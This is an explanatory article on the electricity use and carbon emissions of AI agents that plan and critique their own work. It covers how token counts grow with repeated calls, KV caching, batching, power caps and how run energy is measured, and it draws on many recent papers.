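# The energy and carbon cost of AI agents that plan and critique their own work, and how to reduce it

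## What an agent loop is, and how its electricity becomes carbon

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses the next step of a task until the task ends. The program carries out each step, such as searching files, running code or opening a web page, before the model chooses another. Many agents also have the model write a plan first and criticise its own work afterwards. The model runs on graphics chips (GPUs) in a data centre, and generating the electricity they use emits greenhouse gases. An agent may send the model dozens of requests per task, so a task can use many times the electricity of a chat answer, which takes one request.

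Suppose a program that sorts invoices crashes whenever an invoice has no date. A programmer can paste the faulty function and the error message into a chat window and ask for a correction. The model reads a page of text and writes back a dozen lines. This is one model call, with one input and one output. Nobody has run the new code yet, so if it is wrong, the programmer will find out later.

An agent starts with the project's whole folder of code and a user's complaint. In the first call, the model writes a short plan and outputs a command to search for the word "invoice". The program runs the search and adds the results to its record of the run. The second call opens a file, the third edits it, and the fourth runs the project's tests, two of which fail. In the fifth, the model criticises its own patch and finds that it handles a blank date but not a missing date field. The sixth call rewrites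 the patch, and the seventh runs the tests again, which now pass. In the eighth, the model reports that the job is finished.

Researchers use tasks of this kind to compare agents. SWE-bench is a widely used collection of real software bugs. According to *ReFold* (2026), a paper on condensing agents' histories, a patch counts as a fix in SWE-bench when the tests that reproduce the bug pass and the tests that passed before still do. Eight calls would be a short run. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026), which compares logs from many kinds of service, reports that agents on SWE-bench made about 47 requests per session. A log of real coding-agent use over eight months averaged 83, and open-ended chat averaged 2.3. This is partly because a person types before each call in chat, whereas one request to a coding agent sets off a chain of model calls and tool calls. *CacheWise* (2026) draws this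 contrast from logs of people using such agents on open-source projects.

### Inside a model call

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and otherwise pieces of words. Its context is all the text it reads in one call, including the instructions, the task and, in an agent, the history of the run so far. The model keeps no memory between calls. For the sixth call in the invoice repair to take account of the failed tests, the program has to send the test output again, along with any other information the model needs.

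Agents read far more than they write. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia et al., 2026) cites production figures for GitHub Copilot's coding agent, where the median call had a context of 68,000 tokens and produced 247. In conversational services, the median prompt was 750 to 1,050 tokens and the median answer 80 to 105. The agent's context was therefore about seventy times as long as a conversational prompt, while its output was only two or three times as long as a conversational answer.

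A call has two phases that load the chip differently. In prefill, the model processes the whole input, many tokens at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. In decoding, it writes the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Decoding needs little arithmetic per token, but the chip must fetch large amounts of data from memory for each one, so memory speed limits how fast the model writes.

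Part of that data is the stored state of the text so far. For each token it processes, the model computes two lists of numbers in every layer, a key and a value. To write a new token, it uses an operation called attention, which compares the current position with the keys of all earlier tokens, works out how much weight each token should have, and blends their values accordingly. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the server computes them once and keeps them in a store called the KV cache.

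For each token, the key-value cache stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in every layer of the model. Its size per token is therefore two times the number of layers, times the length of each list, times the bytes per number. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and lists of 1,024 numbers, so at two bytes per number its cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token. A context of 68,000 tokens takes 8.9 gigabytes, more than half the size of the model itself, and the chip has to read all of it for every token it generates.

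The KV cache also makes prefix caching possible. The seventh call in the invoice repair begins with the same text as the sixth, so a server that has kept the keys and values for that text can skip prefill for it and process only the new text. The match has to run unbroken from the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. A change near the top of the context therefore makes the stored keys and values unusable for everything after the change.

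Caching saves a good deal of computation because cached tokens skip prefill, but attention still has to read their keys and values for each token the model writes. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) counted about 260 cached tokens read for every token written during ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One engineer's usage is weak evidence by itself, but larger production logs show similar proportions. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) reports that context made up at least 98% of all tokens in each of four production logs, and was 357 times the output in the log of coding work.

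### Four kinds of loop

Most agents combine a few patterns that researchers published in 2022 and 2023.

The simplest agent loop is to act and observe the result. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model cycle through a written thought, an action such as a Wikipedia search, and an observation of what the action returned. Each was added to the context for the next step. The invoice agent works this way for most of its run, and so do some large commercial systems. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) classifies two production coding agents as ReAct agents, and together they peaked at more than 27,000 active sessions.

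*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced critique and revision. One model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it and revises it, for up to four rounds in the paper's experiments. Every revision prompt contains all the earlier drafts and feedback, so the context grows with each round even if the answer stays the same length.

An agent can also abandon an attempt and start again with a note on what went wrong. In *Reflexion* (2023), by Shinn, Berman and colleagues, an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and after a failure a third component writes the note. The next attempt begins from the original state with that note in its context. The agent usually keeps only one to three notes, so the text carried over is short, but it has to repeat the whole task. In a simulated household, one version ended an attempt after 30 actions, or when the same action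 kept producing the same response.

Tree search explores several continuations, while the other patterns follow one. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model propose several next steps, rate how promising each looked, pursue the best and back out of dead ends. Their test puzzle was to make 24 from four given numbers, and the model marked each partial solution "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". They warned that the method could need 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as writing out one line of reasoning. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (LATS; Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) searched over actions as well as thoughts, so the scores could draw on what a tool or web page had returned. It also added written reflections on failed branches. Going back to an earlier point is easy when the state is only text, because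 the program can paste the old history into a new call, but for the invoice agent it would also mean restoring the files.

These patterns can be nested. Reflexion can wrap a ReAct agent, and LATS builds a tree of ReAct steps. The invoice agent acts and observes throughout, with one round of critique and revision in the middle.

### From watts to grams

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. A machine running at one watt uses one joule of energy per second, or 3,600 joules in an hour, which is one watt-hour (Wh). A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill.

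*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured the electricity used by a machine running a bug-fixing agent on SWE-bench with a 27-billion-parameter model. The machine drew 1,406 watts on average, so in ten seconds it used about 14,000 joules, or 3.9 Wh. Power hardly changed from one turn of the agent to the next, but energy per turn tended to rise during a run because later turns took longer, which fits with a growing context. Measuring only the graphics chips would have missed about 44% of the machine's energy.

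To get from energy to emissions one needs the carbon intensity of the electricity, the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour. The unit is grams of CO2 equivalent, which puts carbon dioxide, methane and other gases on one scale according to their warming effect. Yan, Li and Liu (2026), in *AgentDecarbonizer*, use the standard formula:

operational carbon = energy × carbon intensity

An "operational" figure covers the electricity used to run the task but not the emissions from manufacturing the hardware. An agent run that uses 100 Wh (0.1 kWh) would emit about 21 grams on California's grid, which averaged 208 grams per kWh in 2025, and about 7 grams on Finland's, which averaged 68. Carbon intensity also changes from hour to hour, so for a long run one multiplies the energy used in each interval by the intensity at that time and adds the results.

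The energy figure used in this multiplication is often a guess, because the companies that run the largest models rarely publish energy use per request. Yan and Liu's team estimated that 60 varied agent tasks, run on California's grid on one day in February 2026, emitted 6.6 kilograms, an average of 110 grams per task. They assumed that an output token takes six times the energy of an input token because OpenAI charges six times as much for it, and they also used prices to set the energy of cached tokens. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on whether prices are proportional to energy use.

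Still, there is little doubt that agent loops use a lot of energy. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026), a review that made no measurements of its own, puts the energy of agent workflows at one to several orders of magnitude above that of a single pass. *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary chat reply took 0.32 Wh of GPU energy, while a Reflexion agent answering questions that required several Wikipedia look-ups took 41.5 Wh per question, about 130 times as much. On California's grid, that means carbon emissions of 8.6 grams per question for the agent and less than a tenth of a gram per chat reply. The comparison somewhat favors chat, since the chat requests were not the same hard questions. The calculation also left out batching, which lowers the energy per request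 by serving many requests on the same chips at once.

The same experiment also tested a LATS agent with the same model and the same kind of question. With both agents at their most accurate settings, LATS used 22.8 Wh, just over half as much as Reflexion, and answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 38% for Reflexion. More energy does not guarantee a better answer, so a loop that uses a hundred times as much energy as a chat reply may or may not be worth running. When does the extra energy improve the result, and how much of it can be avoided?

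## Why planning and self-critique multiply the tokens processed

The number of tokens an agent processes grows faster than its number of model calls, because each call's input includes the text that all the earlier calls produced. Ten calls generate about ten times as many tokens as one, but their combined input can easily be thirty times as large. Planning and self-critique both add calls, and self-critique tends to add them late in a run, when the input is longest.

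### The arithmetic of a growing history

Suppose a task begins with a prompt of P tokens. Each call writes o tokens, a tool then returns r tokens, and the program adds both to the history and resends everything. The first call reads P tokens, the second reads P + (o + r), the third reads P + 2(o + r), and so on. Over k calls, the model reads the prompt k times, which makes kP. The additions come to (o + r) multiplied by 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (k − 1), and that sum equals k(k − 1)/2. So:

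tokens read = kP + (o + r) × k(k − 1)/2

tokens written = ko

A model that drafts a short report, then criticises and revises it twice, makes five calls. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens, each call writes 500 and there are no tools, the model reads 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 tokens in turn, because each call includes the prompt and all the earlier output. In total it reads 10,000 tokens and writes 2,500, which is ten times the reading and five times the writing of a single call. Only 3,000 of the 10,000 tokens are text that the model had not read before.

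Later rounds process more tokens than earlier ones. In this example, the model reads 3,500 tokens in the first round and 5,500 in the second, and would read 7,500 in a third, although it writes 1,000 in each. Once the history is much longer than the prompt, doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the total number of tokens read, and the model reads about three times as many tokens in the second half of a run as in the first.

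Real agents follow the formula fairly closely. *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) tests agents that move through a scene, one image at a time, to work out where in the world they are. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the median input rose from about 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the fortieth. If the input had grown by the same amount at each step, the forty steps would have used 674,000 tokens in total, close to the median run's 649,000.

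*Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proves the same formula as a theorem and tests it on 3,000 multi-step plans from real software repairs. The total number of tokens read curved upwards in every plan, and at the median it curved more steeply than the formula predicts, so the amount added to the history at each step tended to increase. In 8,902 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the total curved slightly downwards. This is possible only if later prompts were shorter than earlier ones, so the chat figures cannot have included a resent history and are weak evidence of how many tokens a chat server processes.

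*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests self-critique more directly. It studies programs that try to improve an agent by having a second model read the agent's logs and rewrite its instructions. Half of the 337 rules these programs added with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were instructions to check work again, and none were instructions to read less. The agent made extra calls to follow the rules about checking. Across both models tested, the new instructions made agents read about 16% more tokens per task, while success rates hardly changed. With DeepSeek, most of the increase came from the extra calls, and only about a fifth came from the longer instructions themselves. In comparisons between runs of the same task, agents read 14 to 16% more tokens when they made 10% more calls.

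### How each design changes the count

The table applies the same arithmetic to several agent designs. Every row assumes a 1,000-token prompt, 500 tokens written per step and no tools.

| Design | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Draft and two rounds of self-critique | 5 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| The same, with a 500-token plan first | 6 | 13,500 | 3,000 |
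| Five steps, with a separate critic rereading everything after each | 10 | 22,500 | 2,500 |
| Three attempts of five calls, with notes on the failures | 17 | 38,600 | 7,700 |
| Fifteen calls on one shared history | 15 | 67,500 | 7,500 |
| Tree of five levels, three branches at each, only the best kept | 15 | 30,000 | 7,500 |
| The same tree with every branch kept | 363 | 1,002,000 | 181,500 |

A planner that writes into the shared history adds as many tokens as one more call at the start, since every later call rereads the plan. It can still reduce the total if the plan shortens the run. In *FlowPlan*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code describe its intended repair on a diagram of the faulty function before editing, and then checked the edit against that description. On SWE-bench tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, planning and verification took about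 three or four calls and 80,000 to 170,000 tokens per bug, less than a tenth of the tokens they saved. Other extra stages did worse in the same comparison. With a separate agent to locate the faulty code before the repair, total token use ranged from 15% below the plain agent's to 33% above it, depending on the model and benchmark.

The critic in the table gives a one-word verdict, which I have counted as zero tokens written.

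Critiquing the work after every step more than doubles the number of tokens read, because each critique rereads the whole history. A single check at the end would read only 3,500 tokens. In practice, review can account for most of the tokens a system uses. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a breakdown of token use in ChatDev, a system in which several agents play the roles of a software company. With GPT-5 as the model, the code-review phase used 59.4% of all tokens.

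An agent that starts again from scratch reads fewer tokens than one that continues with its full history. In the table, three attempts of five calls each read 38,600 tokens, while fifteen calls on a single history read 67,500. The 38,600 includes two extra calls that read the failed attempts and write 100-token notes on them, as in Reflexion. The saving comes from dropping the old history, and it shrinks if the new attempt has to repeat the same work. For example, a coding agent that restarts may have to find and open the same files again.

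The number of tokens a tree search processes depends mostly on how many branches the program keeps. If it follows only the best of three candidates at each level, it processes three times as many tokens as a single chain. If the model also rates every candidate in a separate call, the total rises from 30,000 to 67,500 tokens. Keeping every branch of the five-level tree raises the total past a million tokens, so practical tree searches discard weaker branches.

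When several agents work on a task, the number of tokens processed depends on how much of each other's text they read. If three agents take five turns each on a shared transcript, each of the fifteen calls processes the whole history so far. The same agents working separately read 30,000 tokens in total, plus whatever they pass to each other. In one system described in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), the coordinating agent's prompt grows slowly because it receives a fixed-length record of each step instead of the full replies and tool outputs.

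Giving agents separate histories can also increase energy use. In *Long Live the Librarian!*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared bug-fixing agents that used the same model. HyperAgent, a multi-agent system, processed 2.47 million tokens per bug, fewer than the 2.81 million a single agent processed. But HyperAgent wrote 48,500 tokens to the single agent's 16,800, and its GPU used two and a half times the energy. This was partly because its helper agents began each assignment with no memory of earlier searches, so they went back to the same files and copied the same passages into their reports.

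### Counts from running agents

The most systematic comparison, by Kim and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, covers five designs. It is also the source of the previous section's energy figures for Reflexion and LATS. The baseline, chain of thought, writes out its reasoning in a single model call. The next three are ReAct, Reflexion and LATS, described earlier. The fifth, LLMCompiler, first plans which tool calls depend on which others, so that one model call can request several of them.

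The researchers ran these designs on four benchmarks: questions that need several Wikipedia look-ups, shopping on a simulated website, mathematics problems and short programming tasks. They left out unsuitable pairings, such as chain of thought on the shopping site, because chain of thought could not click on anything. Most tests used Llama 3.1 8B on one Nvidia A100 chip, and some used the 70B version on eight.

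The tool-using agents averaged 9.2 times as many model calls as chain of thought, and LATS averaged 71 calls per task. These cannot both be plain averages over all the pairings, because the LATS results alone would raise the overall mean above 20. The 9.2 figure may leave out the shopping tasks, which have no chain-of-thought baseline. On the Wikipedia questions, inputs started at around 1,000 tokens and grew to three or four times that length as the history built up. LATS was an exception because each of its calls included only the path from the root of the tree to the current branch.

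The study dates from June 2025 and used models from 2024. Current coding agents have far longer contexts. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in their daily work. Each user request led to an average of 8.8 model calls. The median call read about 119,000 tokens of stored history and 875 new tokens, and wrote 214. The context grew after nearly every call, by an average of 1,700 to 1,800 tokens when it did.

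With these figures, the formula gives about 1.13 million tokens read for a request of nine calls that starts from a history of 119,000 tokens. Reading the old history nine times accounts for 94% of that total, so within one request, the number of tokens read rises almost in proportion to the number of calls. The quadratic growth has already happened over the earlier requests in the session. Even a small additional check of the answer requires the agent to read about 120,000 more tokens.

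When the context nears the model's limit, the program replaces the history with a summary, and the context starts growing again. Zhu and colleagues saw this in about a tenth of sessions.

A small share of user messages also lead to far more model calls than the average. In a separate log of 153,951 calls, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *TokTier*, found that a typical message led to three to five calls. The busiest tenth of messages each led to at least 27 to 34 calls, depending on the agent, and the busiest hundredth each led to at least 87 to 103.

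Benchmark tasks start with a short history, so we can see the growth within a single run. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer collection of software tasks, Sepidband and colleagues counted 3.7 million tokens per task for Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, and 1.15 million with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. Haiku wrote only 16,800 of its tokens, and Sonnet wrote 6,500. Across all their tests, 96 to 98% of the tokens were history that the server had already stored.

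About two-thirds of Haiku's tokens came after its first substantial edit, when the agent reread files, inspected its changes and ran tests. This stage took about 31 calls, averaging 78,000 tokens each. In one repair, the agent found the right file on its second call, made its first edit on its 29th, and then used 21 more calls for testing and checking.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, compared eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Fixing a bug took on average 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a coding question answered in one go. Input grew quadratically, rather than exponentially as they describe it, because their agent carried its history forward unchanged. The number of calls also depends on how the model works. In the less efficient models, around half of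 all file views and edits were of files the agent had already viewed or edited.

### Why the number of calls is a poor measure of energy

Bahi and colleagues, in their September 2026 survey, propose an "agentic energy multiplier" for estimating how much more energy an agent uses than a single call:

energy of the task = (model calls + tool calls × tool weight) × energy of one call

The tool weight is the energy used by a tool call divided by the energy used by a model call. The survey describes it as low for simple arithmetic and high for compiling and running code remotely, but gives no measured values. The invoice agent from the previous section made eight model calls and six tool calls. If each tool call used a tenth of the energy of a model call, the multiplier would be 8.6.

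The multiplier is a convenient way to see why loops use so much energy, but it counts every model call as using the same amount. In the five-call example, the multiplier is five with or without caching. Without caching, the server processes ten times as much input and five times as much output as for a single call, so the energy should be between five and ten times as high. With prefix caching, the server processes only 3,000 input tokens afresh, three times as many as for one call. The energy may then be less than five times as high, depending on how much it takes to read the stored history.

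Real agents that make similar numbers of model calls can also process very different numbers of tokens. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) reports that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 51 rounds and 0.91 million tokens per coding task. The Haiku repair with 21 calls of checking took 50 calls in all and 2.7 million tokens. Counting only model calls would give the two nearly the same multiplier, even though the Haiku repair processed about three times as many tokens.

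A useful estimate of a run's energy adds up the calls one by one and counts new input, cached input and output tokens separately. Using the run's average energy per call would also make the equation correct, but only someone who had already measured the run would know that average. Cho and colleagues fitted a formula that adds a fixed amount of energy per call to a different amount for each type of token. It accounted for 98 to 99% of the variation in GPU energy between calls.

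## Why a token costs more energy in an agent loop than in a busy chat service

Even with a careful count of new, cached and output tokens, we can calculate a run's energy only for the server on which the energy per token was measured. The same model on the same chips can use thirty times as much energy per output token when it handles one request at a time as when it handles many. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) concludes that energy per token depends not only on the model but also on the hardware, the length of inputs and outputs, and how many requests the server processes together.

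The arithmetic is simple:

energy per output token = power of the server ÷ output tokens per second

A working server draws roughly the same power whatever it is doing, but it can generate sixty times as many tokens per second when serving many chat users at once as when serving a single agent.

### One agent against a busy server

The clearest measurement comes from *Where Does the Energy Go?*, by Luo, Li and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). They ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on a server with two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell graphics chips. They read energy counters on the graphics chips, processors and memory ten times a second, and the server's power sensors once a second, so their results cover the whole machine.

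The server ran three workloads. In the first, an agent tried to fix 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, one at a time. In the second, the model solved mathematics problems, also one at a time. In the third, the server answered chat prompts that arrived at 1 to 16 per second, processing up to about 20 at once.

| Work | Requests | Server power | Output tokens per second | Energy per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
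| Coding agent | One at a time | 1,406 W | about 24 | 58.4 J |
| Competition mathematics | One at a time | about 1,430 W | about 48 | 29.8 J |
| Chat, 1 prompt per second | Batched | 1,185 W | 401 | 2.96 J |
| Chat, 16 prompts per second | Batched | 1,375 W | 1,494 | 0.92 J |

The agent's speed and the power for mathematics follow from the other figures in their rows.

The agent used about 58.4 joules per output token, roughly 63 times the busy chat server's 0.92 joules. Each coding task used about 2,989 kilojoules (830 Wh), which at the agent's rate per token is about 51,000 output tokens in 35 minutes. Multiplying those tokens by the chat server's energy per token would give an estimate of 13 Wh. On California's grid, the 830 Wh would mean about 173 grams of emissions per task.

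The factor of 63 compares an agent that had a server to itself with a server full of chat requests, so it does not apply to all agents. The mathematics problems also ran one at a time, but without tools or a long history, and they used 32 times as much energy per token as busy chat. A factor of about 32 therefore comes from handling a single request at a time, which would raise any chatbot's energy per token too. The remaining factor of two comes from the way the agent works. Luo and colleagues did not run several agents at once, which would have lowered the ratio.

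The same study also tested extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Thinking raised the number of output tokens by 21% on a set of ordinary mathematics problems and by 75% on harder competition problems, but changed the energy per token by less than 1%. A competition problem took 313 kilojoules with thinking and 178 without. A written critique on a machine like this presumably also uses energy in proportion to its length.

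### Decoding waits for memory

To generate a token, the chips must read the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory. At two bytes each, 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes. When the model generated 48 tokens per second for a mathematics problem, the two chips together read about 2.6 terabytes per second.

When a chip serves only one request, it loads each weight, uses it for a single token, and then loads it again for the next. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the arithmetic units as idle during this phase, and *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) adds that they often still draw power.

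*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the waste by dividing a chip's power into static power, which the chip draws whenever it is on, and dynamic power, which depends on what it is doing. If a job uses only 60% of the chip's computing units, the chip still draws its full static power until the job ends, so the job's energy use includes static power for the idle 40%.

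A faster chip may not help a single request much. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compared four Nvidia chips running models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one request at a time. The L4 reached about 81% of its peak memory speed. The H100, whose memory is more than ten times as fast, reached only 27% of its own peak because it kept waiting for the CPU to send the next small piece of work.

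Since decoding waits for memory, an operator can often lower a chip's power without slowing it down. Luo and colleagues tested per-chip power caps on the mathematics and chat workloads, but not on the agent. Caps of 500 and 600 W had no effect, because each chip drew only about 420 W on mathematics. A cap of 400 W reduced power without lowering throughput. At 300 W, the chips slowed their clocks so far that throughput fell by a factor of 3.1. Energy per token rose to two and a half times its level at 400 W, because the rest of the server had to stay on for three times as long.

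For chat at four prompts per second, by contrast, the 300 W cap gave the lowest energy per token of all the settings, 4% less than at 400 W.

The right cap also depends on the chip and the model. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, ran models of about 4 billion parameters on an H200, a chip rated at 700 W. Decoding drew only 147 to 292 W for single requests and for batches with short outputs, so even a 280 W cap changed the speed by less than 3%. Locking the computing cores at a lower clock speed worked better, saving up to 32% of decoding energy with almost no loss of throughput. With large batches and long outputs, however, the 280 W cap cut throughput by as much as 44%.

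### Batching spreads the cost of reading the weights

When a server processes twenty requests together, it reads each model weight once to compute the next token for all twenty. In the chat test by Luo and colleagues, going from 1 to 16 prompts per second raised the power of the graphics chips by about a fifth, from 662 to 802 W. The number of tokens written per second almost quadrupled, so energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2. Nearly all of this reduction came by 8 prompts per second, and going from 8 to 16 reduced energy per token by less than 2%.

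Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Agents Live?*, fitted a formula to this effect. They measured the energy of an Nvidia A100 chip running Qwen2.5-7B, with batches of 2 to 256 requests. With b requests in the batch, the results were approximately:

energy per output token = 3.2 ÷ b + 0.02 joules

energy per input token = 0.02 to 0.03 joules, whatever the batch

Most of the 3.2 joules goes to reading the weights, which the whole batch shares. The 0.02 joules include the energy for reading each request's own keys and values, which other requests can't use.

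Suppose an agent's call has 1,000 new input tokens and 200 output tokens. In a batch of 2, writing the output takes 324 joules and processing the input takes about 25. In a batch of 64, writing the output takes 14 joules, while processing the input still takes about 25. The larger batch cuts the call's total energy to about a ninth, and processing the input uses most of what remains.

Batching therefore greatly reduces the energy agents use, but it also makes the growth of their input matter more. On an almost empty server, energy use rises with the number of tokens the agent writes, which grows in proportion to the number of calls. On a full server, it rises with the number of tokens the agent reads, which grows quadratically with the number of calls without prefix caching. Fortuna and colleagues found this pattern in groups of agents that all read each other's messages. Raising the batch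 size from 16 to 256 cut energy use by 38% for a pair of agents, but by only 15% for a group of thirty.

Estimates of how much energy batching saves vary widely. Chung and colleagues tested 46 generative models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 chips and found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Ma and colleagues found that it fell by a factor of more than 20 between a single request and a batch of 32. The results are compatible because going from one request to a handful saves the most, so the saving depends heavily on the starting batch size, and Chung and colleagues aimed to measure servers as companies run them.

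### Chips wait while tools run

An agent's next call usually depends on what a tool returns, so the graphics chips sit idle for that agent until the tool finishes. Luo and colleagues recorded about 800 W across their two chips while the model was writing and about 150 W while tools ran. The power draw of the whole server fell by less, because its ordinary processors were running commands and tests.

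Waiting cannot have mattered much in that experiment. The two chips averaged 785 W over the coding tasks, close to their power when fully busy, so they probably waited for less than a tenth of the time. Long contexts are therefore the likelier reason the agent's coding tasks used twice as much energy per token as the mathematics problems.

The chip is idle for longer when an agent's tools are slower. In the comparison of five agent designs described in the previous section, Kim and colleagues found that the chip was idle for up to 54.5% of a run. Their agents waited an average of 1.2 seconds for each Wikipedia look-up, but only about 20 milliseconds for a page of the simulated shop, which ran on the same machine.

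A server can fill these gaps with other agents' requests. When Kim and colleagues ran ReAct agents one at a time, the server completed 0.10 Wikipedia questions or 0.19 shopping tasks per second. Running many agents at once raised these rates to 2.6 and 1.2 per second, increases of 25 and 6.2 times, though each task took about twice as long on average. The Wikipedia questions gained more because their longer waits had left more time to fill. They did not report energy for this test. The energy saving per task must be smaller than 25-fold, since a busy chip draws more power than an idle one, but the power readings from the Blackwell server suggest that most of the throughput gain would carry over to energy.

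Tools can also limit how many agents a server can run at once. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) timed five agent systems on two machines. Tools running on ordinary processors took up to 88% of the time, in a chemistry agent that computed the shapes of large molecules. For a coding agent, commands and scripts took 25 to 38% of the time on the machine with the slower graphics chip and up to 65% on the machine with the faster chip. Doubling the number of coding tasks from 64 to 128 on the machine with the faster chip made the average command take almost twice as long, but slowed the average model call by only 6%. Adding more agents at that point mostly lengthens the queue for the ordinary processors, and the graphics chip sits idle again.

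Zhu and colleagues found that in everyday coding work, tools accounted for about 60% of the time between a developer's request and the final answer. Most tool calls took a fraction of a second, but the 4% that lasted more than a minute made up 85% of all tool time. During a long test run, a large commercial service can use its chips for other customers, but a developer running a model on a private machine has no other users to serve and pays for the idle power.

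### Longer contexts lengthen each turn

A context of a few thousand tokens barely changes the energy used in decoding. In the mathematics tests on the Blackwell server, outputs averaged about 10,500 tokens for competition problems and 1,800 for ordinary ones, yet energy per token differed by no more than half a percent. Coding agents have contexts of around 100,000 tokens, well beyond that range.

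Prefill uses a lot of energy if the server has not cached the context, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) measured single calls with up to 32,672 tokens of context on a GB10, a small Nvidia chip for desktop machines. In the fitted curve for uncached calls, the term that grows with the square of the context length alone adds about 800 joules at 32,000 tokens. When the context was cached, the same 32,000 tokens added about 74 joules.

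Decoding also tends to slow down as the cached context grows, because the chip has more to read. Zhu and colleagues estimated that Codex generated about 74 tokens per second with a 12,000-token context and about 55 with a 185,000-token context. Speeds varied widely at every length, so context was only one of several influences. The model's design also affects energy use. Ma and colleagues tested a model in which most layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of keys and values for every token. With large batches and 16,000-token texts, it used 2.6 times less energy per output token than a standard design.

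Long contexts also take up memory, so fewer requests fit in a batch. Chung and colleagues show this with Qwen 3 32B on one B200 chip. For chat, with answers averaging 627 tokens, the chip could handle 512 requests together and used 0.151 joules per token. For science questions that needed about 7,000 tokens of reasoning, it could handle only 128 and used 0.312 joules per token. Even with 128 requests in both cases, the longer texts used 1.5 times as much energy per token.

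The problem is far worse for coding agents. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up 16 gigabytes, and an agent's context of 68,000 tokens takes another 8.9. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory therefore has room for seven such agents, or for more than 400 chats of 1,000 tokens each. With seven agents in the batch, the chip reads about 11 gigabytes per token generated, which is a seventh of the weights plus one agent's entire context. With 100 chats, it reads 0.3 gigabytes per token. An agent's token therefore requires nearly forty times as much reading, even when seven agents share the chip.

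The example suggests that a coding agent's token would use more energy than a chat token even if both ran on full servers. However, memory traffic is only a rough guide to energy, and models that store less per token would narrow the gap.

An agent waiting for a tool worsens the memory shortage because its stored context still occupies the chip's memory. The server could delete the context, but it would then have to repeat the prefill when the tool finished. *Idleness is Relative* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that ranks agents by how much of their recent time they spent waiting. It keeps the busiest agents' contexts on the graphics chip and moves the others to the server's ordinary memory. In tests based on real coding sessions, it raised throughput under heavy load by an average of 64% over the best existing method.

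## How the energy of a run is measured, and why published figures disagree

Researchers can meter their own servers, but nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can meter the machines that run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini. Most energy estimates for the agents people use every day are therefore calculations, and they vary widely.

Published energy estimates vary widely even for ordinary chat, but they agree fairly well when they describe similar services. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy used by AI tasks, 33 of them for a short chat answer. After adjustments to make them count the same equipment, those 33 range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of about 100. The five that describe the standard models of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a similar large service, range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh.

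Estimates of agents' energy use do not agree yet. They come from three methods: metering one's own hardware, modelling a commercial service, and multiplying token counts by a figure for energy per token.

### Metering one's own hardware

Many graphics chips keep a running total of the energy they have used, which a program can read before and after a run. Intel's server processors have similar counters. Servers usually also contain a small management computer whose sensors measure the power drawn by the whole machine.

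*Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, a 2026 paper on training neural networks, reports that data-centre chips have an energy counter, but the workstation and consumer chips that most academic groups own do not. On chips without one, a program has to read the power at intervals and add up the readings, which is less precise. The paper's software labels every energy figure with its measurement method. It does not count zero as a measurement, because a counter that had silently failed would make an experiment look extremely efficient.

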